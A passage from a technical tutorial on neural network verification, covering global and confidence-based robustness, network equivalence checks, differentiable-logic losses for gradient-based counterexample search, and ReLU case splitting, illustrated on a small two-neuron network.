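If one of the two inputs is known in advance, its output is a known number, so a single network is enough. For example, a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins contains networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. The benchmark's monotonicity queries start from a given set of sensor readings and consider shifts of 5% to 20%. Such a query takes much less computation, but it covers only inputs near those readings.

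### Global robustness

The search for an altered deer also has one known input, the photograph. Global robustness makes the same demand of every input at once:

for all x, x′: if x and x′ differ by at most ε, the network gives them the same label

No useful classifier satisfies this, because inputs on opposite sides of the border between two labels can be arbitrarily close together. For example, the small network labels (0.8, 0.499) as A and (0.8, 0.501) as B.

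Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore brought in the network's confidence. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the confidence is the highest of these. Their property requires equal labels only if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ. The query is then:

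there exist x, x′ that differ by at most ε, with confidence(x) > τ and different labels

With two classes, the confidence depends only on how far one score leads the other. A confidence above 60% means a lead of more than ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. On the small network, changing each input by at most ε changes the lead by at most 2ε. At ε = 0.2, the lead changes by at most 0.4, too little to overturn a confident label, so the property holds. At ε = 0.3, the property fails because the network labels (0.8, 0.25) A with 62% confidence and (0.8, 0.55) B with 52% confidence.

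A Lipschitz condition limits how far the output can move relative to the input, as the factor of 2 does here, and is a property of pairs of inputs. During training, Fischer and colleagues require such a condition to hold for every pair in which one input lies near one training image and the other near a second training image.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that the confidence-based property is still too strict for systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. In its symmetric version, a pair counts only if the network is confident about both labels, while the original, asymmetric version requires confidence about only one. The small network passes the symmetric test at ε = 0.3 because the lead would have to change by more than 0.81 to go from one confident label to another, and it can change by at most 0.6.

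A high confidence threshold can make either version vacuously true. The small network's scores never differ by more than 1, so its confidence never exceeds about 73%. At a threshold of 80%, both versions hold at any radius because no input reaches the threshold.

The 2024 method joins two copies of the network, approximates softmax with straight line segments, and passes the result to Marabou, an existing verifier. Athavale and colleagues tested it on four networks with at most 50 neurons each. For a credit-risk network, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%. For the other three, they proved robustness at thresholds above 50%, in 50 seconds or less.

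They also checked fairness, where the two inputs are people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender but match, within a tolerance, in everything else. For a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the verifier took 26 seconds to find a pair who differed in ethnicity and got different labels, even at 99% confidence. At 99.9%, it took 171 minutes to prove that no such pair exists. That proof doesn't cover predictions made with less confidence, which may be nearly all of the network's predictions.

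A tool called TwoSafe handles larger networks by tracking the difference between the two copies. Suppose the inputs can lie anywhere in the small network's square, and x and x′ differ by at most 0.1. Score A lies between 0 and 1 in each copy, so analysing the copies separately shows only that the two values of score A differ by at most 1. But x1 − x2 differs by at most 0.2 between the copies, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the two values of score A also differ by at most 0.2. TwoSafe calculates such limits layer by layer, along with a range for each copy.

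For this calculation, TwoSafe builds x and x′ from a shared part between 0.05 and 0.95, and adds a separate shift of at most 0.05 to each. This produces exactly the permitted pairs. If x′ were x plus a shift of up to 0.1, it could range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the tool might report counterexamples outside the permitted inputs. When the limits are too loose to settle the query, the tool halves the range of the shared part or of a shift and tries again. Halving the input range itself would lose pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which lie on opposite sides of the cut.

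Athavale and colleagues ran TwoSafe with a limit of two hours per query. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | Threshold | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (passing the bar exam) | 4 | 7 | 0.001 | 60% | proved in 1.3 s | proved in 2.0 s |
| LHC (particle physics) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | timed out | proved in 58 s |
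| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 99% | proved in 2.4 s | proved in 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | timed out | proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 99% | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| HAR (activity recognition) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | ran out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | timed out | proved in 11 s |

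The counterexample for HAR also answers the asymmetric query, because a pair with two confident labels violates the stricter property too. HAR has the most ReLUs but is much faster to check than ACAS Xu, probably partly because its training penalised large weights. The limits can also loosen as they pass through ACAS Xu's six hidden layers.

Low thresholds are harder partly because TwoSafe simplifies the confidence condition. For a threshold of 60%, it requires only that the highest score lead each of the others by 0.405. This is equivalent to the original condition when there are two classes, but with five, as in LHC and ACAS Xu, an input can meet it at a confidence of only 27%. The tool then has to rule out many pairs that the property doesn't cover. At a threshold of 99%, the lowest confidence that meets the simplified condition is 96%, so the simplification makes little difference.

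These results are a large advance on the earlier method, which could handle 15 ReLUs by the same researchers' count, but the radii are tiny. HAR's scale runs from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.001 is 0.05% of the range. The ACAS Xu result, though called global, covers an interval of only 0.08 for the distance and 0.05 for each speed, on inputs scaled to the range from −1 to 1. The definition also takes the highest score as the network's choice, whereas ACAS Xu acts on the lowest, so the proof applies to the actual advice only if the researchers reversed the scores first.

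### Comparing networks

A formula can also contain two different networks. Fischer and colleagues give an example with two classifiers of handwritten digits:

```
find   i[28, 28]
where  i in [0, 1],
       class(NN1(i)) = 8,
       class(NN2(i)) = 9,
       i[0:9, :] = nine[0:9, :]
```

The query searches for an image that one network labels 8 and the other labels 9. Its last line copies the top nine rows from a picture of a nine and leaves the other 532 pixels free. The query can reveal an error without anyone knowing the right label in advance, because if the two networks disagree about a digit, at least one of them is wrong. However, the resulting image could be a meaningless pattern, since the query does not require the lower 19 rows to look like part of a digit.

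After compressing a network by removing weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantisation), or after retraining it, an engineer would rather prove that the old and new versions never disagree. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) distinguish several meanings of "equivalent", such as having scores that agree within a tolerance or having the same labels. They proved that finding an input that two ReLU networks label differently is NP-complete, so in this respect comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one.

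The choice matters because networks with nearly equal scores can still give different labels. Suppose compression changes the constant in h2 of the small network from −1 to −0.9. Score A stays the same and score B rises by at most 0.1, so the original and compressed networks are equivalent within a tolerance of 0.1. But at (0.8, 0.48), score A is 0.32 in both networks, while score B rises from 0.28 to 0.38, which changes the label from A to B.

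Almost any compression will slightly move a border between labels, so Teuber and colleagues propose requiring the same label only where the original network's confidence reaches a threshold. With a 60% threshold, the original small network has a lead of at least 0.405 there, which a change of 0.1 can't reverse, so the compressed copy passes.

The threshold also makes the proof easier. VeryDiff, the tool TwoSafe is based on, tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. A small difference is useful if the original label has a clear lead, but proves nothing if the lead can be arbitrarily small. Accordingly, Teuber and colleagues found that tracking this difference sped up checks of scores and confident labels, but slowed down checks of all labels.

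On pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved that the scores agreed within the tolerance for 352 queries, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 175. VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples, though, at 62 compared with 110. On pruned ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved 150 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 121, and VeryDiff's median speed-up on queries that both tools solved was 15.4.

Teuber and colleagues tested queries about confident labels on pruned versions of particle-physics networks like the LHC one. VeryDiff proved 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. Some guarantees were very weak. For three networks, neither tool could prove anything below a confidence of 99.99999%. VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the two networks' weights become more different, for example after heavy pruning.

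For such comparisons, VNN-LIB 2.0 has the `isomorphic-to` declaration, with which a user declares that two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights. The shapes of their inputs and outputs must match, but the number types may differ, which suits a quantised copy. A solver can't copy its limits from one network to the other, as it can with `equal-to`, but it can pair each neuron with its counterpart and track the difference between them. Neither declaration may refer to a network that is itself declared equal or isomorphic to another, so a user with three versions would link the second and third to the first.

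A verifier can reuse an old proof instead of comparing the networks. A proof that a query is unsatisfiable often depends on a small group of contradictory conditions, called an unsatisfiable core. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes these cores from the original network and checks whether they still rule out a counterexample in the compressed one. Many did after quantisation, which suggests that the ReLUs mostly stayed on or off as before. Pruning was more disruptive and made the search require more computation. The method's overall running time was disappointing with the conventional solver it used.

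*SimCert* (2026) provides a weaker guarantee. According to *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), it certifies with a stated probability that a compressed network behaves like the original. Each such certificate or proof covers one compressed network, so a developer who tries ten quantisation settings has to check ten networks.

### Hidden neurons

Another query by Fischer and colleagues starts from the deer photograph and keeps the label "deer", but requires one neuron to output 0:

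```
find   i[32, 32, 3]
where  i in [0, 255],
       class(NN(i)) = 4,
       ‖i - deer‖∞ < 25,
       NN(i).l1[0, 1, 1, 31] = 0
```

The last line picks out a neuron in a convolutional layer by its position. A witness is an image close to the deer photograph that the network still labels "deer" although this neuron is off, which shows that the label does not always depend on the neuron. This differs from disabling the neuron and running the original photograph again, because the query changes the image and not the network. The activations of other neurons may therefore change as well.

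On the small network, someone can check whether label A is possible with h1 = 0. It isn't, because score A equals h1 and would have to exceed score B, which is never negative. With h2 = 0 the query is satisfiable, and the reference input (0.6, 0.2) is a witness. Label A therefore depends on h1 but not on h2. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query for h1 is:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input  X real [2])
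  (declare-hidden H real [2] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (== H[0] 0.0))
(assert (> Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The remaining conditions are four bounds on the inputs. The `declare-hidden` line gives the name H to the intermediate result labelled `relu_out` in the ONNX file. Unlike the names of the inputs and outputs, `relu_out` has to match the file, so exporting the network again can break the query. Roy and colleagues suggest using such declarations to study attention mechanisms, or the internal code that one part of a network passes to another.

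Retraining may change the role of the neuron at a given position, so a query about that neuron can remain valid but change in meaning. Conditions on inputs and labels do not have this problem.

### Generated images

The deer query allows small changes to every pixel, but it can't easily describe a deer seen from another angle. A user can describe such a change with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Changing those numbers can alter the whole picture. If the user connects the generator's output to the classifier's input, the two form one larger network, and the search is over the short list of numbers.

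Fischer and colleagues give a query for a generator G that draws digits from 100 numbers and a requested class. With shorter names, it reads:

```
find   n[100]
where  n in [-1, 1],
       class(NN(G(n, 1))) = 7
return G(n, 1)
```

The query searches for a picture that the generator draws as a 1 and the classifier labels a 7. It has 100 unknowns, instead of one for each of the 784 pixels, and needs no reference input. A witness is often easier to recognise than a random pattern of pixels, but it may expose a fault in the generator instead of the classifier. If the generator has drawn something that looks like a 7, the classifier's answer is reasonable. The `return` line lets the user inspect the picture and decide which network is at fault.

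The competition benchmark cGAN reduces the search even further, to five inputs. Its generator takes the distance to another vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a 32×32 or 64×64 pixel image of what a car's camera would see. A second network, the discriminator, takes the image and estimates the vehicle's distance. The property is that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of distances given to the generator. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, so the calculation for each part of the region can still be heavy.

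The LinearizeNN benchmark uses a similar arrangement for a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft's controller works from camera images, which a generator produces from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment. A condition on the aircraft's position can therefore be written as a limit on one of the generator's inputs, when it would be almost impossible to write in terms of pixels.

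The networks in Dist Shift, a benchmark on changes in the kind of data a network receives, have 792 inputs. A 28×28 image of a digit has 784 pixels, which suggests that the networks take a whole image and eight numbers describing a change to it. If a query fixes the image, only those eight numbers vary.

An "unsatisfiable" answer covers only the images that the generator can produce from the permitted input values. If cGAN's generator never learned to draw fog, a proof about it doesn't cover foggy roads, even when the verifier has covered all five inputs completely. Even a real photograph taken on a clear day may not exactly match any generated image, so the proof may not apply to it. The proof for cGAN also shows only that the discriminator's estimate agrees with the distance given to the generator. Someone would have to compare generated images with measured ones to check whether the picture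 really shows a vehicle at that distance.

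## Searching with gradients

A falsifier can search by gradient descent. It turns the formula into a loss, a number that is zero where the formula is true and positive where it is false. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each input value changed slightly. The software used to train networks can calculate this quickly, even for thousands of input values. The search moves the input a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until it finds an input with zero loss, which is a witness, or runs out of time.

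### From a formula to a loss

In DL2, Fischer and colleagues define a loss for each comparison and then combine these losses. In the table, t and t′ are any two quantities, such as two scores, and φ and ψ are any two formulas.

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | a fixed penalty ξ if t = t′, otherwise 0 |
| t < t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′" |
| t = t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t" |
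| φ and ψ | loss of φ + loss of ψ |
| φ or ψ | loss of φ × loss of ψ |

The penalty ξ can be any positive number. Fischer and colleagues set it to 1 and found that the choice made little difference. The table has no row for "not" because DL2 first pushes every negation inward until it disappears. For example, "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t, and "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ or not ψ".

By the main theorem, the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. The proof uses the fact that no rule can produce a negative loss. For single comparisons, max(t − t′, 0) is zero exactly when t ≤ t′, and the penalty for t ≠ t′ is zero exactly when the two terms differ. The loss for "and" is a sum, and a sum of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero. The loss for "or" is a product, which is zero if at least one factor is zero. Pushing negations inward doesn't change when a formula is true,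 so the theorem holds for formulas of any length.

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) objects that such a theorem is of little use because in practice the loss is never exactly zero. This objection is stronger for training than for queries, where the search stops when the loss reaches zero, as it often does. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that following the gradients leads to a witness.

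The rule for "or" can make the search stop too early. A query that checks whether a photograph keeps the label "deer" joins nine comparisons with "or", so its loss is a product of nine numbers. If every other class scores 0.1 below "deer", the loss is 0.1⁹, or one billionth. Its slope with respect to each of the nine numbers is 0.1⁸, so an optimiser that stops when the slopes become tiny might stop there without changing the label.

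### Gradient steps on the small network

At ε = 0.4, the small network's query allows x1 from 0.2 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.6, and requires score A < score B. The loss for this comparison is max(score A − score B, 0), plus 1 if the scores are equal. The search can enforce the input limits separately from the loss by moving any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). With a step size of 0.2, each step subtracts 0.2 times the loss's slope for each input from that input.

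| Input | Score A | Score B | Loss | Slopes for x1 and x2 | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 and −1 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | the search stalls |
| (0.8, 0.4), a restart | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 and −2 | (0.8, 0.8), clipped to (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | not needed | witness found |

The first attempt starts at the reference input and reaches a point where the two scores tie. The loss there is just a fixed penalty, which has no slope. (The first ReLU is at its corner, where software usually sets the slope to 0. Setting it to 1 would only move the search to (0.2, 0.6), another tie, where both ReLUs are off.) No other loss based on the two scores would help in this area, because both scores are 0 throughout it. The restart succeeds because both ReLUs are on at (0.8, 0.4), so raising x2 lowers score A and raises score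 B.

A start succeeds if x1 + x2 is above 1 and fails if it is below 1, apart from rare cases where a step lands exactly on a tie. Below 1, the second ReLU is off, so the slopes don't show how to raise score B. Each step then lowers x1 by as much as it raises x2, and the sum never gets above 1. The successful starts fill three eighths of the box, while the witnesses fill about 11%.

Gradient search has a larger advantage over random sampling at ε = 0.31, where witnesses fill only 1.3% of the box but 28% of starts lead to one. Ten random starts with gradient steps would find a witness about 96% of the time, compared with 12% for ten random points. Each start takes more computation than testing a single point, since it runs the network several times and calculates slopes, but the higher success rate clearly justifies it here.

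### Making the search work on photographs

The deer query from the section on writing formulas has 6,144 limits on pixel values. Putting them all into the loss would make it hard to minimise, so DL2 passes them to an optimiser called L-BFGS-B, which accepts a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The loss then has 11 terms, nine for comparisons between scores and two for distance conditions. L-BFGS-B uses gradients from recent steps to estimate how the loss curves, which helps it choose the next step.

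The upper limit on distance applies to the largest difference between any colour value and its original in the deer photograph. Usually only one value has the largest difference, so even if hundreds are too far from the original, the slope is zero for all but one of them. DL2 therefore splits the limit into one comparison per value, which gives every value that is too far away a nonzero slope. The count of 11 includes the limit as a single term, before this split.

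Distance terms can also compete with the label terms. When discussing training, Fischer and colleagues explain that terms of very different sizes can lead an optimiser to work greedily on only one of them. For training, they take the distance limit out of the loss and enforce it by projection, as in the worked example. For queries, they describe doing this only for conditions written as ranges, such as `i in [0, 255]`.

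The loss depends on the units too. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) point out in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* that DL2 measures absolute differences, so "21,000 ≤ 20,000" has a loss of 1,000 and "21 ≤ 20" has a loss of 1, although both are wrong by the same proportion. In the deer query, the distances are on a scale from 0 to 255 and the scores are on whatever scale the network learned. Changing the units of the pixels would therefore change which terms dominate the loss.

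DL2 also compares scores instead of probabilities, to avoid numerical problems. If L-BFGS-B finds no solution within a set time, DL2 restarts it from a new point chosen by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling method in which each point depends on the one before.

### DL2's query experiment

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 in 2019 with 18 query templates and five image datasets. They filled in each template ten times per dataset, with different networks, classes and images, and gave each query 120 seconds. Two templates needed a generator or a discriminator, which they did not have for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. That left 880 queries, of which DL2 solved 835, usually within 40 seconds. It solved 785 out of 830 when one template that only ran a network on a given input is excluded.

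Most of the failures involved a distance limit. Two templates differed only in this limit. Both started from a given image and searched for an input with a chosen label.

| Dataset | Solved without a distance limit | Average time | Solved with a distance limit | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 of 10 | 0.18 s | 10 of 10 | 6.38 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 | 0.18 s | 10 of 10 | 1.76 s |
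| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 0.33 s | 10 of 10 | 6.59 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10 of 10 | 0.54 s | 9 of 10 | 32.15 s |
| ImageNet | 10 of 10 | 8.30 s | 1 of 10 | 12.01 s |

The three templates with a distance limit account for 33 of the 45 unsolved queries. On ImageNet, DL2 solved 2 of 30 queries with such a limit and 129 of 130 without one. Its good overall result therefore depends heavily on queries that don't limit how much the image can change. The extra terms may have made the search harder, or some of the limits may have been too tight for any witness to exist. Fischer and colleagues say they do not know whether the unsolved queries have solutions.

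They also tested how well the search works with more conditions. They looked for a change to a picture of a nine that would give it another label, and required the values of the change to increase from left to right in every row. This added 756 comparisons, but DL2 still succeeded for all nine target labels, in 101 seconds on average. When the values also had to increase down every column, for a total of 1,512 comparisons, it succeeded for only one label within 300 seconds.

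An "or" between two distant alternatives caused less trouble. One query was for a number i below −c or above c. Between these limits, the loss is (c + i)(c − i), or c² − i², which peaks at i = 0. A search that starts anywhere else between them moves toward the nearer limit, and DL2 found a solution for every c tested, up to about four million.

### Other translations of "and" and "or"

Fuzzy logics are an older way to turn formulas into numbers. They give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and a search tries to raise the degree for the whole formula. Fischer and colleagues show how this can fail with a small example. The formula requires two numbers, x0 and x1, both to equal 1. A system called Probabilistic Soft Logic translates it into max(x0 + x1 − 1, 0). At (0.2, 0.2) this is 0, and it stays 0 after any small change, so the search has no direction to follow. DL2's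 loss is |x0 − 1| + |x1 − 1|, which has a slope of −1 for both numbers there, so four steps of size 0.2 reach (1, 1).

*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) compares DL2 with four fuzzy logics and with STL, a translation developed for conditions on signals over time. The table shows some of the laws each one satisfies.

| Translation | "a and b" | Improving either part always helps | Repeating a condition changes nothing | Grouping makes no difference | A result of "true" is reliable |
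|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | a + b | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | no | no | yes | no |
| Yager | a variant of Łukasiewicz with an adjustable exponent | no | no | yes | no |
| Product | a × b | yes | no | yes | yes |
| STL | a formula with exponentials | yes | yes | no | no |

For a query, the last column matters most, because the search stops when the result is "true". Under Łukasiewicz logic, "a or b" is the smaller of a + b and 1, so two half-true statements make a fully true one, and a search could stop at an input that meets neither condition. As originally defined, STL treats any positive number as true, so it lacks the single value for "true" that the formal test needs.

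The first of these laws, shadow-lifting, affects how quickly the search progresses. Gödel logic takes the minimum of two conditions' truth values, so only the less true condition contributes to the gradient. With the product, both contribute, but the gradient becomes very small when both conditions are far from true.

Breaking the law on repetition is less serious, because it changes the path of the search but not the witnesses. For example, writing the small network's score condition twice doubles DL2's loss at the reference input to 0.8 and also doubles the slopes. The first step then goes to (0.2, 0.6) instead of (0.4, 0.4).

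No translation can satisfy all of the first three laws. Let a ∗ b be the value of "a and b". If grouping makes no difference and repetition changes nothing, then a ∗ (a ∗ b) = (a ∗ a) ∗ b = a ∗ b. If improving the second part always improves the result, two different second parts can't give the same result, so a ∗ b must equal b. The same argument for the first part shows that a ∗ b equals a, which is impossible when a and b differ. Ślusarz and colleagues reported that the original proof of this result did not work in their framework, but the argument above applies whenever "always improves" holds at every value. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) later checked many of these laws with Rocq, a program that verifies proofs, and filled gaps in earlier proofs about shadow-lifting.

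A recent alternative is quantitative linear logic (QLL). *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) translates "a and b" into (1/p)·log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), where lower values are better and p controls how closely the result follows the larger of a and b. Unlike DL2's loss, the value can fall below zero, so it still has a slope after a condition becomes true. However, repeating a condition adds (log 2)/p to the value, or about 0.14 when p is 5, which can give the result the wrong sign. At that setting, two conditions with values of −0.1 are both true, but "and" gives about 0.04. A search that uses QLL should therefore test the original formula before it stops.

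### When a failed attack means very little

Flinkow and colleagues also measured how much a gradient search can miss. They trained MNIST classifiers with different translations, so that the label would stay the same within a radius of 0.2. They then attacked each network with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and ran the verifier Marabou on randomly selected test images for up to 30 seconds each. The figures are averages over five training runs.

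| Translation used | Attack found nothing | Verifier proved the label safe | Verifier gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

For the Gödel network, the attack suggested that about 95% of images were safe, but the verifier found counterexamples for more than 99% of the images it checked.

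The direction of the search probably explains much of this. The attack starts with the property that should hold and tries to raise its loss. On the small network, the property is "score A ≥ score B", with a DL2 loss of max(score B − score A, 0). This loss is 0 and flat at the reference input, so the attack has no gradient to follow. A DL2 query first negates the property and then lowers max(score A − score B, 0), which has a usable gradient at the same point. The poor result for DL2 is therefore weak evidence against DL2's own queries. The comparison between translations is also uncertain because each row concerns different networks, and the DL2 attack figure had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across training runs.

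### Turning a property into a standard attack

Researchers have written many attacks that look for a changed label near a given input. DNNF, by David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matt Dwyer, applies these attacks to other properties. It rewrites the property and the network so that a counterexample to the property becomes a changed label in a new network.

The small network shows how such a rewriting can work. A new first layer takes two numbers z1 and z2 between 0 and 1, and calculates x1 = 0.2 + 0.8·z1 and x2 = 0.6·z2. Every point in the permitted box then corresponds to a point within 0.5 of (0.5, 0.5), so the attack has an ordinary reference input and radius. New final layers calculate ReLU(score A − score B + 0.001) and output the label "counterexample" if the result is 0 and "no counterexample" otherwise. If an attack on (0.5, 0.5) changes the label to "counterexample", it has found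 an input where B beats A by at least 0.001. Without this margin, a tie would also count as a counterexample.

If the query joins several conditions with "and", the new layers can sum one ReLU per condition, which gives almost the same number as DL2's loss. The reduction's main advantage is therefore the choice of search methods. In the 2021 competition, the DNNF team used its own version of PGD, but the tool can also run attacks from two popular Python libraries, foolbox and cleverhans. According to the team's description in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, the tool could also handle conditions that compare an output directly with an input, which the standard query files of the time did not clearly support.

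*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF to look for failures in physical systems controlled by software. The method trains a network on data from the system, then searches for an input that makes the network's output enter a forbidden region. DNNF turns this search into a set of ordinary robustness problems for attacks such as PGD and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every input by the full radius in the direction indicated by the slope. On the small network at ε = 0.4, that step goes from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6), which is a tie, so the attack fails. A witness found on a network that imitates a system also has to be tried on the system itself, since the network may be wrong at that point.

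### Sampling the outputs

SobolBox, which can report "unsatisfiable" without a proof, estimates the range of each output from test points spread evenly over the permitted inputs by a Sobol sequence. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes a closely related tool by the same developer in more detail. That tool tests 20 points per input, so 100 for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and improves the most promising results with L-BFGS-B. It then gives the estimated range of each output to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. If Z3 shows that no violation is possible within these ranges, the tool reports that the property holds. Otherwise it checks whether any sampled point is a counterexample, and reports "unknown" if none is.

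Z3's reasoning is exact, but the ranges it receives are only estimates. Suppose the small network's only output is A's lead, and the query at ε = 0.31 is whether that lead can be negative. The lead is exactly 0 in the flat area where both ReLUs are off, which makes up about 8% of the box. Elsewhere it is positive, except in the narrow strip of witnesses and at a few points on the strip's edge. If none of the 40 test points lands in the strip, the one with the smallest lead is almost certainly in the flat area. L-BFGS-B then starts there, where the gradient is zero, so the estimated minimum stays at 0 and the tool wrongly reports that the property holds. If the points were independent and random, this would happen in more than half of runs, though the tool's more even spacing should help somewhat.

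Das tried the tool on 50 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. In 319 seconds it reported 20 as holding, 15 as violated and 15 as unknown. At least one of the 20 "holds" results is wrong. The tool reported that property 2 holds on two of the networks for encounters that follow an earlier turn, but Katz and colleagues had checked all 36 such networks and found counterexamples on 35.

SobolBox entered nine of the 16 regular benchmarks in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues counted 317 witnesses from it and 1,082 from the winner, α,β-CROWN. The organisers marked 55 of SobolBox's answers as incorrect or missing a counterexample. This rose to 437 when they accepted counterexamples that missed the required condition by up to one millionth, to allow for rounding differences between computers. Many of the additional errors are therefore borderline cases, but they still show that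 an estimated range can settle little when the true output is close to the limit.

NNV, a verifier that first simulates a fixed number of inputs, entered 15 benchmarks and found 354 witnesses. These totals suggest that sampling alone misses many witnesses, although the tools also differ in other ways and SobolBox skipped seven benchmarks.

### Combining gradient search with a verifier

On very small networks, gradient search may have no advantage even in speed. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tests ten small networks that replace numerical simulations of physical processes. The total mass they predict should not increase, but Z3 found a violation on every network in at most 1.8 seconds, while gradient search took 1 to 4 seconds. Z3 also found the largest violation on seven of the ten networks, and its advantage was clearest on the one-layer networks. On the two-layer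 networks, gradient search was competitive and sometimes found larger violations.

For larger networks, a gradient search usually comes before any attempt at a proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN does this. The verifier first runs PGD from a large batch of starting points and stops if any of them leads to a counterexample. Otherwise, it tries a quick proof and, if that fails, divides the input region into smaller parts. It repeats the gradient search on each part, because counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller region.

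The small network shows why this can help. At ε = 0.4, plain PGD from the reference input stalled at (0.4, 0.4). Suppose the verifier splits the box at x1 = 0.6 and searches the right half from the same input. The first step would again reach (0.4, 0.4), but x1 must now stay at or above 0.6, so the search moves to (0.6, 0.4) instead. The next step raises x2 to 0.6 and leaves x1 at 0.6. At (0.6, 0.6), score A is 0 and score B is 0.2, so the search has found a witness.

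## Searching exhaustively

A gradient search can't prove that a query has no witness, however long it runs. To prove that, a verifier has to cover every input in the region. It does this by dividing the infinitely many inputs into a finite number of groups that it can handle with algebra. Verifiers are now quite good at this. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of the annual competition in July 2026 answered 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 queries, more than half of them with a proof that no witness exists.

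### Four cases for two ReLUs

Fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves only linear expressions. The first ReLU of the small network is on if x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and then h1 = x1 − x2. It is off if x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and then h1 = 0. The two cases overlap when x1 − x2 = 0, but this is harmless because both give h1 = 0. Two ReLUs give four cases, each with a short list of linear inequalities. At ε = 0.25, x1 lies between 0.35 and 0.85, and x2 lies between 0 and 0.45.

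| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Conditions for this case | What "B above A" requires | Result at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | x1 + x2 − 1 > x1 − x2, so x2 > 0.5 | impossible, since x2 ≤ 0.45 |
| on | off | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 > x1 − x2 | impossible, since x1 ≥ x2 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | x1 + x2 > 1, so x2 > 0.5 | impossible, since x2 ≤ 0.45 |
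| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 > 0 | impossible |

Every input belongs to at least one case, and B cannot win in any of them, so the query is unsatisfiable. At ε = 0.4, x2 can reach 0.6, and B can win in the first case. B's lead there is 2·x2 − 1, which is largest at x2 = 0.6, for example at the input (0.8, 0.6). The third case also has witnesses, such as (0.5, 0.6), but a tool can stop at the first witness it finds.

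This method is complete for ReLU networks because the number of cases is finite, and standard linear programming software can settle each one. But every additional ReLU doubles the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number.

Most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a straight line, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. With 50 ReLUs, there are at most 1,276 regions, compared with about 10¹⁵ combinations. The number of regions grows much faster with more inputs, which is one reason networks that process photographs are harder to verify than those that handle aircraft encounters. A practical verifier has to rule out large groups of combinations without listing them, and the main engines do this in different ways.

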